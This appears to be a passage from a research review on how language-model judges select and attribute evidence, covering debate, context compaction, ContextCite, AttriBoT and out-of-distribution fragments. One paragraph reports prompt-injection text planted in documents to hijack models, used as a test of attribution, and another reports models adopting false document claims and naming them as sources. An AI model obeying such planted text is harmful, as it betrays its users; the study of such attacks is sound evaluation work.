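*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full, rather than reading comprehension. Adding a critic to a model that defends its own solution helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Leaving out the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the earlier gains from debate came from finding evidence in text the judge could not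 see, which would also explain why snippets alone did so well for Parrish's readers.

People may need arguments more when no text settles the matter. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. A debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single advocate left it at about 50%. The 57.6% is not high for a choice between two statements, but the researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Results for model judges were mixed. Without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

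### Later questions about the same text

In all these tests, the model answers the same question that the evidence was selected for. AI agents on long tasks often have to shorten their context and then answer questions that nobody had foreseen. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, had GPT-6 Luna estimate the probability that each sentence of a text was needed to answer a given question, and kept the highest-ranked sentences. For one paragraph about Pushkin, the question was whether he was a published and recognised author. The two sentences kept did not mention his transfer from the capital in 1820, so the model could no longer answer a later question about that year. Two sentences chosen at random happened to include the transfer.

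On 300 paragraphs from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, keeping a quarter of the tokens in this way beat random deletion by 11.4 points on the original question. On later questions it did 0.4 points worse, a difference indistinguishable from zero. That average combines two opposite effects. In a version of the test that kept a quarter of the sentences, selection beat random deletion by 4.3 points on later questions that shared evidence with the original. It did 2.9 points worse on those that shared none, because it kept only 18% of their evidence, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

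The result depends on how closely the questions are related. In clinical trial reports, selecting sentences for one claim also helped with later claims that relied on other sentences. In records of customer-service agents, where later steps need exact order or product numbers, selection beat random deletion by 22.3 points.

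## Whether the selected evidence explains the model's answer

Someone who sees a selected sentence next to a model's answer will probably take it as the reason for the answer. The inference goes like this:

1. When the judge sees only sentence s, it is confident of answer a.
2. When the judge sees the full passage, it answers a.
3. Therefore, the judge answers a because of s.

A search agent checks the first premise whenever it selects a sentence, and one more run of the judge checks the second. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because they describe runs on different inputs. Another sentence in the passage may support a just as well, or the judge may answer a regardless of what the passage contains. The conclusion also requires that s matter to the answer when the rest of the passage is present.

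### One dialogue, three convincing sentences

An example from Perez and colleagues shows how strong an assumption that premise is. In a DREAM dialogue, a woman asks a man what changes he expects in the next 50 years. He predicts that people will find it harder to tell humans from machines and that a computer will work like the human brain. When she protests, he says this is only his imagination. The question is what the speakers are talking about, and the options are computers in the future, people's imagination and possible changes in the future. The last is correct. For each option, the search agent found a sentence for which the larger BERT judge model, shown that sentence alone, assigned the option a probability above 99%.

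The first premise therefore holds for all three sentences. But the judge can choose only one option when given the full dialogue, so at least two of the sentences did not decide its answer. The third sentence may well be the reason for the judge's answer, but its score is not evidence that it is, because the other two scored just as high.

Perez and colleagues chose this dialogue to illustrate their best agent on DREAM, so it can't show how often such cases occur. They are probably more common with questions about the gist of a conversation than with questions about a date that the passage mentions once.

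### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting text, along with two measures of faithfulness that are now standard. Both start from the answer a that the model gives on the full passage S, and compare its probability there with its probability on a reduced passage:

sufficiency = p(a | S, q) − p(a | E, q)

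comprehensiveness = p(a | S, q) − p(a | S without E, q)

Despite the name, a lower sufficiency score is better, because it means the model is almost as confident with the evidence set E alone as with the whole passage. A high comprehensiveness score means the model loses confidence without E, so the evidence is necessary. When E is a single sentence, comprehensiveness equals the leave-one-out score.

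An agent that maximises p(a | E, q) also minimises the sufficiency score, because p(a | S, q) is fixed. A good sufficiency score therefore shows only that the search worked. Comprehensiveness is a more independent test, except for methods such as Lee and colleagues' combined score, which also rewards choosing evidence whose removal lowers the answer's probability.

Similarly, evidence marked by people should be enough to justify the answer, but it need not include all the text that supports it. For some of their datasets, DeYoung and colleagues therefore had annotators go back and mark all the supporting text. They offered their two measures only as a starting point.

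### When two sentences state the same fact

Suppose sentences s and t state the decisive fact equally clearly (the probabilities are invented):

| What the judge sees | Probability of a |
|---|---|
| Full passage | 0.95 |
| s alone, or t alone | 0.92 |
| Full passage without s, or without t | 0.94 |
| Full passage without both | 0.30 |

Sentence s has an excellent sufficiency score of 0.03, but its comprehensiveness is only 0.01, about what an irrelevant sentence would get. An agent that adds sentences would pick s or t first, while leave-one-out would rank both near the bottom. Together, s and t have a comprehensiveness of 0.65.

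The two methods disagree because they measure different things, and neither shows which sentence the judge used when it had both. The judge may have used only s, even if it could have used t had s been missing. Removing a sentence shows what the judge does with the remaining text, which is not always what it did with the full text.

Testing pairs of sentences would find a fact that is stated twice, but a passage of 18 sentences has 153 pairs, and the test would miss a fact stated three times. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) reports that in one dataset of questions about documents, 24% of the lists of candidate quotations contained both a marked and an unmarked quotation for the same fact. An existing method for finding evidence masks each part of a page, keeps the part whose masking most lowers the answer's probability, and discards ambiguous cases. It retained 68% of the questions whose fact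 had no copy, but only 11 of the 30 whose fact had one.

Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, found that models often keep their answer when annotated evidence is deleted. They tested four open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on questions that require several facts. From each passage, they deleted a sentence that annotators had marked as supporting the answer and, separately, an unmarked sentence of the same length. In 63% to 78% of these pairs, neither deletion changed the answer. Their main test used only these pairs and compared how much each deletion lowered the original answer's likelihood. Deleting the marked sentence lowered it more in 53.9% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

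Leave-one-out did poorly on this test, but the test excludes the cases where a deletion changed the answer, and one would expect the score to work best in those cases. Annotators' marks also don't show what a model uses. Some of the unchanged answers were probably guesses that never depended on the marked sentence.

Lei and Liu's detector compares the model's scores for every possible first token of the answer before and after the deletion, instead of following only the chosen answer. It picked out the marked deletion in 82.7% of the same cases, and it worked as well when they left out the 1,000 most likely tokens. The deleted sentence had therefore influenced the model's output even though the answer stayed the same, so detecting such an influence does not show that the answer depended on the sentence.

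### Measuring influence from the full context

Newer methods aim to identify what influenced an answer the model has already given. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies text that caused the model to produce a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports the statement. For example, a sentence that the model misreads can cause a false answer that nothing in the passage supports.

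Their method, ContextCite, deletes sentences at random and fits a linear formula to the results. In each run, every sentence has an even chance of being deleted, and the number of runs is typically between 32 and 256. The formula is:

log-odds of the response ≈ b + w1v1 + w2v2 + … + wdvd

Here vi is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if not, and the weight wi is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This keeps the number of runs small, because the number needed grows roughly with k × log d when only k of the d sentences matter.

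ContextCite handles the two equivalent sentences, s and t, better than leave-one-out does. Suppose nothing else in the passage matters, so the probability is 0.95 with both sentences, 0.94 with one and 0.30 with neither. In log-odds, s adds 3.60 when t is missing and 0.19 when t is present. Random deletion removes t half the time, so the fitted weight for s (ignoring the penalty) is the average, 1.90. Leave-one-out gives s only 0.19. The fitted formula is still inaccurate, because it predicts 0.50 instead of 0.30 for a passage with neither sentence. With five copies of a fact, only about one run in 32 would delete them all, and the rest would show almost no effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to struggle when many sentences repeat the same information. They advise users to set some runs aside and check the formula's predictions against them.

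In experiments with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 runs consistently matched or beat leave-one-out and rankings based on attention weights, gradients or similarity. Trinh and colleagues later ran it on three models and three datasets, where its predicted ranking of random deletions correlated with the actual ranking at between 0.77 and 0.97. These tests all use deletion, so they confirm that the scores predict the effects of deletion.

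Planted instructions make a more independent test because the experimenter knows what caused the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted text into documents to hijack the model's output. On Phi-3-mini, ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90% of the handwritten attacks and 85% of the successful computer-optimised attacks. On Llama-3-8B, it did so in 90 of 91 successful attacks. In one of the misses, the planted text was meant to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and the model did refuse. ContextCite instead ranked first a sentence about a war protester who had set himself on fire. However, the model also refused to summarise the article without the planted text. The refusal therefore had two sufficient causes, and counting this case as an error means assuming that the planted text was responsible.

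*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds up leave-one-out, which scores each sentence by how much the response's log-probability falls when that sentence is deleted. It reuses the model's calculations for the text before the deleted sentence. It can also delete whole paragraphs first, then test individual sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. A small model from the same family can score the large model's response. Together, these shortcuts can be over 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out and 30 times faster than generating the response.

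AttriBoT's shortcuts lose little accuracy. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. This suggests that the scores mostly reflect how the text supports the response and depend little on anything peculiar to the large model. The effect of deleting a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' separate scores. If two sentences in a paragraph stated the same fact, deleting either one alone would have little effect, so the sum would badly underestimate the effect of deleting both. HotpotQA paragraphs therefore probably contain few such pairs. Liu and colleagues mainly judged AttriBoT by its agreement with exact leave-one-out, which misses repeated facts, so a method that agreed with it perfectly would miss them too.

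### Knowledge in the weights

Deleting a sentence can also fail to change an answer because the model learned the fact in training. Trinh and colleagues give the example of software documentation that says df.append() works in version 1 of the pandas library. A model that already knows this will answer correctly without the sentence, so the sentence gets a low score although it supports the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who mentioned this behaviour earlier, regard it as unintuitive but not wrong, since the model did not rely on the context.

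To study the effect under controlled conditions, Trinh's group fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity texts so that the models would hold the knowledge in their weights. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions asked without a passage from 42.2% to 76.6% for LLaMA3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B. For each of 1,987 questions, the group assembled a passage from six segments, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from related texts not used in fine-tuning. GPT-4o joined the segments into a continuous document.

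One study tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context and keeps the highest-scoring parts. A part's score is either its effect when added to an empty context or twice its effect when deleted from the full one, whichever is larger. TokenShapley compares the model's internal vectors for the response with those for the context.

Even before fine-tuning, sufficiency and necessity can differ widely. On Qwen3-32B, the three segments that TracLLM ranked highest improved accuracy over no passage by as much as the full passage did, but deleting them from the passage lost only 44% of that improvement. The single segment that ContextCite ranked highest produced 57% of the improvement on its own, and deleting it lost 7%.

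The main test compared each method's ranking of the segments before and after fine-tuning. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to agreement at the top:

| Method | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Two random orderings of six segments would score about 0.3 on this measure, so some of these rankings agreed about as little as random ones would. After fine-tuning, the scores themselves also fell for the three methods that use the response's probability, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly.

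Trinh and colleagues call this unfaithful because they think a segment that supports the answer should get the same credit whether or not the model also knows the fact. But if a score is meant to measure what the answer depends on, it should fall once the model no longer needs the passage. The ranking should change too, because the fine-tuning texts contained only three of the six segments. The experiment also lacks a comparison with models fine-tuned on unrelated text, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning in general. It does show that these rankings depend on the model as well as the passage, so they cannot measure how well a sentence supports an answer.

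Trinh's group also tested whether the scores could identify which segments came from the fine-tuning texts. They added a rule to each method that turned its scores into a guess about the source. The best result was 0.52, where chance was 0.5, and changing the cut-off didn't help.

This result counts less against the methods than it seems to, because the test used only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without a passage and the original model did not. Since the fine-tuned model needs none of the six segments to answer these questions, deleting an unfamiliar one should matter as little as deleting a familiar one. The labels also record where a segment came from, not whether the model used it. The test does confirm that a low score is ambiguous, since it can mean that a segment is irrelevant or that the model has already learned its content.

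*Cited but Unused* (2026) reports similar difficulties in telling whether a model took a statement from its context or from memory. Across six models, leave-one-out had an AUC between 0.541 and 0.667 (0.5 is chance). Deleting the entire context did somewhat better, at 0.619 to 0.751. ContextCite, with 64 runs for each statement, reached 0.507 on the one model it was tested on, which is indistinguishable from chance. More deletions do not help if the model can still produce the same answer from memory after each one.

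### Looking for the source inside the model

The model's internal state might show whether an answer came from the passage or from memory when deletion cannot. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, first tested which names three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters could recall without a passage. They then deleted the known names from the passages, so that only memory could supply them, and left the unknown names in, so that only the passage could. Small classifiers given the models' internal vectors distinguished the two cases with an F1 of up to 0.96. Classifiers given only the wording of the passages reached about 0.65 to 0.67, so differences in wording explain only part of the higher score.

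The training examples leave out cases where the passage and the model's memory agree, because nobody knows the correct label for them. These are the cases that cause trouble for deletion. The classifiers also do not identify a particular sentence, so at best they could warn that a selected sentence was unlikely to be the source of the answer.

Another approach is to ask the model where its answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked this of four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and edited the models' stored intermediate results between the answer and the question about its source. Replacing the document at that point never changed the model's report in the main experiment, but copying in the stored results for an identically worded question and answer from a run with a different document changed it every time. The report therefore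 depends on something the model computed while answering, not on rereading the document afterwards.

A model's report of which source it used is not necessarily accurate. When a document stated that Paris is the capital of France, the models named it as their source, although they also answered "Paris" when the document was about something else. Afendulev and colleagues say the stored state may reflect that a relevant document was available, that the model used it, or both.

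### A judge that starts near certainty

Knowledge in the weights affects selection by adding as well, because a judge that knows the answer is already confident before it reads anything. Here are invented probabilities of the correct answer for two judges, one of which knows the fact:

| What the judge sees | Judge that does not know | Judge that knows |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 0.25 | 0.97 |
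| An irrelevant sentence | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| The supporting sentence | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The supporting sentence raises the first judge's probability of the answer by 0.66 more than the irrelevant sentence does. For the second judge, the difference is 0.01, and a trivial change in wording could reverse it. Log-odds make the second judge's difference look larger (gains of 1.12 and 0.42), but they magnify accidental differences near certainty just as much. TracLLM's score includes this kind of gain, and its scores were among those that fell after fine-tuning.

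When the target answer is false, the gain can instead be very large. A judge that already gives "Paris" a high probability as the capital of France might give "Tokyo" a probability of 0.01 without a passage and 0.90 after a passage stating that the capital is Tokyo. That gain of 0.89 is far larger than the 0.02 for a sentence that correctly names Paris, although both sentences state their answer equally plainly. Current models do accept such false statements when instructed to trust the document. In Afendulev and colleagues' experiments, the models gave the document's false answer and named the document as their source in at least 92% of runs. Comparing gains across answers can therefore make a false statement look like much stronger evidence than a true one.

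The exam stories used in 2019 limit the problem, since no judge could have learned beforehand why Alice handed back her letter. But models can guess some of the answers from the options. On long RACE passages, a BERT model trained without passages answered 40.2% of the questions correctly, and the judge Perez and colleagues trained on short passages did only four points better with the full text. The judge may have reached many of its correct answers with little help from the passage, and a selected sentence would then get credit for an answer the judge would have given anyway. Measuring the judge's probability without a passage takes one extra run, and reporting it would reveal such cases.

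### What would convince the model

None of this refutes the original method. Perez and colleagues wanted to find the strongest evidence for an assigned answer, and they distinguish this from earlier work that used similar techniques to explain what a model had learned. Their search finds what would convince the model by trying the candidates and recording the result. Anyone with access to the judge can check a claim that a sentence is sufficient by running the judge on that sentence. The claim requires no assumption about the rest of the passage or the model's internal workings.

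Sometimes people only need to know whether the selected sentences are sufficient to produce an answer. Someone testing a system for weaknesses may want to find out whether one misleading sentence could make it give a chosen wrong answer, and doesn't need to know why it normally gets the answer right. Sufficiency is closer to explanation if the judge answers from the selected sentences alone, though the rest of the passage can still affect which sentences the agent selects. Even then, several selected sentences may repeat each other, and the judge may already know the answer.

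For a judge that does read the full passage, four runs go a long way towards showing whether a sufficient evidence set is also an explanation. The probabilities below are invented:

| No passage | E alone | Full passage | Passage without E | What the runs show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.30 | E is enough, and the judge needs it |
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 | E is enough, but so is something else |
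| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.40 | The judge needs E together with other text |
| 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | The judge gives this answer without any text |
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.08 | E would convince the judge, which now prefers another answer |

Only the first row gives good grounds for saying that the judge answers as it does because of E. That pattern is most likely when a passage states a fact once and the judge could not have learned it elsewhere. The second row leaves open whether E is the cause. A search agent sees only the first two columns while it works, and three of the five rows have the same entries in those columns. Those columns also depend most on whether the judge's probabilities are meaningful when it reads a fragment or nothing.

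## What a model's probability means on a fragment of a passage

The 2019 judges learned to answer questions from whole passages, but a search agent runs them on one to three sentences. Such a fragment is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the inputs in the model's training data. The softmax still returns probabilities, but training never penalised the judge for bad probabilities on fragments, so a value of 0.85 may reflect what the judge learned about evidence or may be arbitrary.

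### The judge's output and a careful reader's estimate

The judge's raw output p(a | E, q) is easy to confuse with the probability that a well-calibrated reader would give after seeing only E. That reader knows that the rest of the passage is missing, considers every passage S that could contain the sentences, and averages over them:

r(a | E, q) = sum over all passages S containing E of P(S | E, q) × P(a | S, q)

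In the concert example, the judge gave the delayed train a probability of 0.55 after reading only that the pianist arrived at half past eight. Suppose 100 equally likely passages could contain that sentence, and the train is the right answer in 40 of them (these numbers are invented too). The careful reader would then give the train a probability of 0.40. Nothing in the judge's training brings its 0.55 closer to 0.40.

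Vafa and colleagues call a model compatible if its predictions from incomplete text agree with such an average. They tested this on an artificial language in which the right answer is known. Each string has 17 random binary digits, an equals sign and a last digit that matches the majority. A calibrated reader who has seen only a single 1 should give a final 1 a probability of 0.60. That probability rises to 0.79 after three 1s and reaches 1 only after nine. A model trained on complete strings failed to reflect this uncertainty when given only a few digits. A second model, trained with randomly hidden digits, came close to the correct probabilities. The two predicted the last digit of complete strings equally well, so a test on full inputs would not have revealed the difference.

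When the only visible word is "the", anywhere but in first position, GPT-2's top prediction for the next word is another "the". Vafa's group fixed this by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on 163 million words of web text, with random words hidden half of the time. They chose the number of visible words at random before choosing which words to show, because hiding each word on a coin flip would almost always leave about half of a 1,024-token text visible. The training took 15 hours on one graphics card and did not harm predictions from full text.

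It also shortened the greedy sets in the test with the irrelevant aside, from an average of 13.1 tokens to 7.1. Some of the extra words had probably served only to make the fragment intelligible to the model. The "the" failure depends on words keeping their original positions with gaps between them, so it would not occur in a judge that receives its sentences joined into one short text.

### Confident answers to meaningless questions

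Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed that a model can remain confident with very little of the question. They left the passage intact and repeatedly removed the least important words from the question for as long as the model gave the same answer. For a SQuAD question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on, the model still gave the correct answer when only the word "did" was left, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

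The shortened SQuAD questions averaged 2.3 words. People's F1 score fell from 80.6 on the original questions to 31.7 on the shortened ones. When people compared a shortened question with randomly chosen words from the same question, they preferred the shortened one only 53.7% of the time. Another question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and its passage gives practice sites for both teams. The first word removed was "Broncos". Without it, nobody could tell which team the question was about, but the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9.

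Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training never teaches a model to be unsure of an input with no right answer. A search agent is even more exposed to this problem because it picks whichever fragment gives the highest probability, whereas their procedure only had to preserve a prediction.

But a model's confidence on a meaningless fragment is not always random. The researchers also shortened sentences from SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They gave 150 of the shortened examples to a model with a different architecture, which made the same prediction as the first model 81.3% of the time. That is too often to be chance, so both models had probably learned the same shallow cues from the training data, such as words that are common in contradictions.

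### An explanation of the wrong thing

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that if deleting text from a trained model's input changes its output, the deletion caused the change. They therefore think it is too weak to object, as is often done, that nobody can tell whether the model's confidence fell because information disappeared or because the input became strange. A model that had learned to read such inputs might have behaved differently, but it would have been a different model.

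Hase and colleagues propose that people expect an importance score to reflect how the model has learned to treat words as evidence. On unfamiliar inputs, the output also depends on the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the designer's settings. They therefore argue that a score computed on these inputs conveys something other than what people expect, and they call this kind of explanation "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

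They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, one replaces it with BERT's mask symbol and records the change in probability. The mask never appeared in the sentiment training, so the model's output for it is largely arbitrary. Suppose two training runs both give "delightful" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask 0.30 and the other gives it 0.80 (invented numbers). The word's importance is then 0.65 in the first run and 0.15 in the second, although both runs learned the same thing about "delightful".

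The argument relies on a claim about what people expect, which Hase and colleagues assert without a survey. It also depends on how one describes the result. Perez and colleagues mostly claim that a given sentence would convince a given judge, which remains true even if the reason is an accident of training. In that case, it may be false to say the judge has learned that the sentence supports the answer.

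### Five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words: deleting them, replacing them with the mask symbol, setting their vectors to zero, blocking the model's attention to them, and averaging the model's predictions over replacements that another language model suggests. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on film-review sentences, with ten random seeds for each combination. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Within each comparison, every method removed the same tokens, so differences in accuracy come from the method and not from the lost information.

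Masking words and blocking attention did best. Plain deletion, the closest of the five methods to what a search agent does, was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa on the film reviews. Averaging over suggested replacements comes closest in principle to the careful reader's estimate, but it was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method. That comparison was not quite fair, because the model's answer under the other four methods was a majority vote over ten random removals, while averaging was so slow that it got only one removal per example.

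Hase and colleagues retrained models with an extra copy of every example in each batch, keeping the original label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This raised accuracy on inputs with tokens removed by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods. Accuracy on full inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

Keeping the label looks wrong, since a few leftover words may not support it. But the training loss takes care of this on average. Suppose the same fragment turns up in many training examples, with answer a correct in 60% of them. If the model gives a the probability p, its average loss is

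−0.6 × log p − 0.4 × log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.6. The best possible model therefore reports how often the answer is right given the fragment, as the careful reader does. In practice few fragments recur exactly, so the model has to generalise from similar ones, and the result is only approximate.

Feng and colleagues used a different target, training their models to spread probability evenly over the answers when given a shortened input. After this training, the question about Tesla shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52, and people's F1 on shortened SQuAD questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. This target has a drawback for evidence selection, because some fragments do settle the question, and a judge should be confident when given them.

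The two groups also disagree about random thinning. Feng's group trained models to be uncertain on randomly shortened inputs and found that this did not help. Hase's group found that training on randomly thinned inputs did help when they kept the original labels. But when they trained on fragments from a real search, only in the last round, some of the models scored much like the untreated ones. Neither experiment shows that a judge trained on random fragments is reliable on the unusual fragments that a search finds.

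### How easily a search reaches certainty

Hase and colleagues next measured how well various methods could find small sets of words that preserve a model's prediction. The simplest method, random search, tries random sets of a given size, using up to 1,000 runs of the model, and keeps the best. The table gives random search's results in percentage points for standard BERT models and for models retrained on thinned inputs. Lower sufficiency scores and higher comprehensiveness scores are better.

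| Dataset | Average tokens | Sufficiency, standard | Sufficiency, retrained | Comprehensiveness, standard | Comprehensiveness, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 24 | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| BoolQ | 120 | −0.58 | −2.51 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| FEVER | 279 | −1.51 | −1.24 | 32.47 | 18.84 |
| MultiRC | 315 | −7.42 | −5.97 | 35.29 | 22.19 |
| Evidence Inference | 482 | −17.05 | −12.69 | 42.81 | 26.48 |

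On SNLI, where a model judges the relation between two sentences, the standard model scored −1.54, meaning it was slightly more confident on the words found by random search than on the full text. The retrained model was 15.38 points less confident on its best sets than on the full text. The scores average over sets containing 5% to 50% of the tokens, so some sets had only two or three tokens. Few such fragments would let a careful reader judge the relation, so the standard model's near-perfect score reflects how it reacts to fragments more than the quality of the explanations. Hase and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence is easier to push to either extreme when the inputs are unfamiliar to it.

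Retraining changed sufficiency much less on the four datasets with longer texts, which are more like the exam passages. On MultiRC, the retrained model was still almost six points more confident with the selected words than with the full passage. Higher confidence on a fragment is therefore not always an accident, since a selection can leave out text that favours another answer.

Comprehensiveness fell by 13 to 24 points on the same four datasets. That test leaves most of the text in place, so a model's probability can be untrustworthy even on a nearly complete passage. This weakens one argument for backward selection, which starts with nearly complete passages. But these experiments removed scattered tokens, which breaks up the grammar. Removing whole sentences leaves readable text, so the effect on a judge may well be smaller.

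Of the methods compared on these datasets, only parallel local search consistently beat random search. It starts from ten random sets, repeatedly tries swapping a kept word for a removed one, and accepts the swap if the score improves. On MultiRC it improved sufficiency from −7.42 to −10.17 for the standard model. Greedy forward selection was not tested, so these results do not show whether it would beat random search.

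### Current language models and short texts

Unlike the 2019 judges, current language models train on texts of every length and receive prompts of every length, so a question with a single sentence of context is an ordinary input for them. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much preceding text LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B need to predict the next token. Even in documents of about 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough for a correct and confident prediction in 75% to 80% of cases.

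The researchers hid the earlier text but kept the original positions, much as in the GPT-2 test that produced "the the". These models therefore cope with at least some missing context. However, the researchers counted only cases in which the model was already right and confident with the full text, and the visible part was always continuous. Sentences picked from different parts of a story, with pronouns that refer to missing people, are less natural than a continuous passage.

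Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, found that the way of removing text still matters. They took seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters and kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attention weights. They then counted how often this selection preserved the model's prediction better than random selections of the same size. In one version they deleted the other tokens, and in another they replaced them with tokens from unrelated examples:

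| Model and task | Others deleted | Others replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

The two versions fell on opposite sides of Basu and Chakraborty's 55% threshold in 5 of 28 comparisons. We cannot tell from a disagreement which version is right, because the words borrowed for the replacement can favour another answer. But the disagreements do mean that a score obtained in only one way is less reliable than it looks.

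Comparison with random selections is useful for larger models too. Basu and Chakraborty applied it to the written reasoning of ten models, including Gemini 3 and Grok 4. The result disagreed with the ordinary comprehensiveness score in 44% of cases. In 49 of the 53 disagreements, the ordinary score was favourable even though removing random parts of the reasoning did similar damage. An evidence agent's selections should likewise be compared with random sentences from the same passage.

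Models are familiar with short prompts, but they still often answer when the evidence is missing. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tested 39 models that were told to answer only from the supplied text, or else say they did not know. Of these, 35 answered without enough information much more often than they declined to answer when they had enough. All 39 drew on internal knowledge to some degree, and in most model families the larger models did so more. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct option from medical questions and offered "insufficient information" as a choice. Even the better models chose it less than 40% of the time.

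These studies record which answer a model gives, not whether its probabilities are calibrated, and a model can answer while unsure. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models answered many questions correctly even when the supplied text was insufficient. A more direct test would compare a model's probabilities on matched pairs of questions, one answerable and one not. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes a way to make such pairs by deleting a single example from a solvable language puzzle.

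Conversational models can also respond to a fragment in ways that BERT could not. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that unnatural text can make a model refuse to answer, and that removing a comma can change its prediction. If the model's output shifts toward a comment that the passage seems incomplete, the probability of every listed answer falls. Dividing by the total for the listed answers hides this drop, so it helps to check that total before trusting the ranking of the sentences.

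### What retraining costs

Training a judge on random subsets of sentences would be a reasonable precaution for anyone who uses it only for measurement. They don't need the original judge, and an average loss of 0.7 points is small. The retrained judge would also have seen empty passages in training, so its probability with no sentences would be a meaningful baseline for measuring the first gain. That baseline would include whatever the judge can guess from the question and options, as it should.

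The training subsets should be random. An older remedy retrains a model on inputs from which an explanation method has removed the important parts, but Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) describe in *F-Fidelity* how the pattern of removals can itself give away the answer. Similarly, a judge trained on sentences chosen to support the correct option might learn to recognise the style of selection instead of weighing the evidence. Zheng's group fine-tune on random removals, and when they test an explanation they never remove more than the model saw removed in training. A judge that will read one sentence out of 18 would therefore have to be trained with removals of up to about 94% of the passage.

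Fine-tuning a model that people already use produces a second model, and an explanation of the second need not hold for the first. Basu and Chakraborty point out that retraining tests whether the model would be faithful if it understood altered inputs, while an audit has to test the model as deployed. Hase and colleagues avoid the mismatch by recommending that people use the retrained model for the task. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) do the same with RoBERTa in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They mask between 0% and 100% of the tokens in half of each training batch, and add a statistical test for whether a masked input still appears unlike the inputs the model was trained on. Failing the test is a warning, but passing it does not prove that the input resembles the training data.

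A model can also be trained from the start to tolerate missing text. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked text, so hidden words were part of its training throughout. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The comparison does not isolate how masking affected performance, because the model also has components that make it easier to interpret.

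Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model can do none of this. They can still compare the chosen sentence with random ones, first with the other sentences deleted and then with them replaced by neutral text. If the chosen sentence scores higher than the random ones in both tests, its score is less likely to be an artefact of how the fragment was made.

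## Sentences that raise the probability without supporting the answer

Even a judge that handles fragments well can favour an answer for a bad reason. It may have learned to match words or to exploit habits of the people who write exam questions, and training on random subsets of sentences would not necessarily prevent either. Discussing such cases requires a definition of support that does not depend on the judge. A sentence supports an answer, even a wrong one, if it gives a careful reader who trusts the passage more reason to choose that answer. Alice's remark that she cannot pay supports the "no money" option, because a reader who knew nothing else would reasonably believe her.

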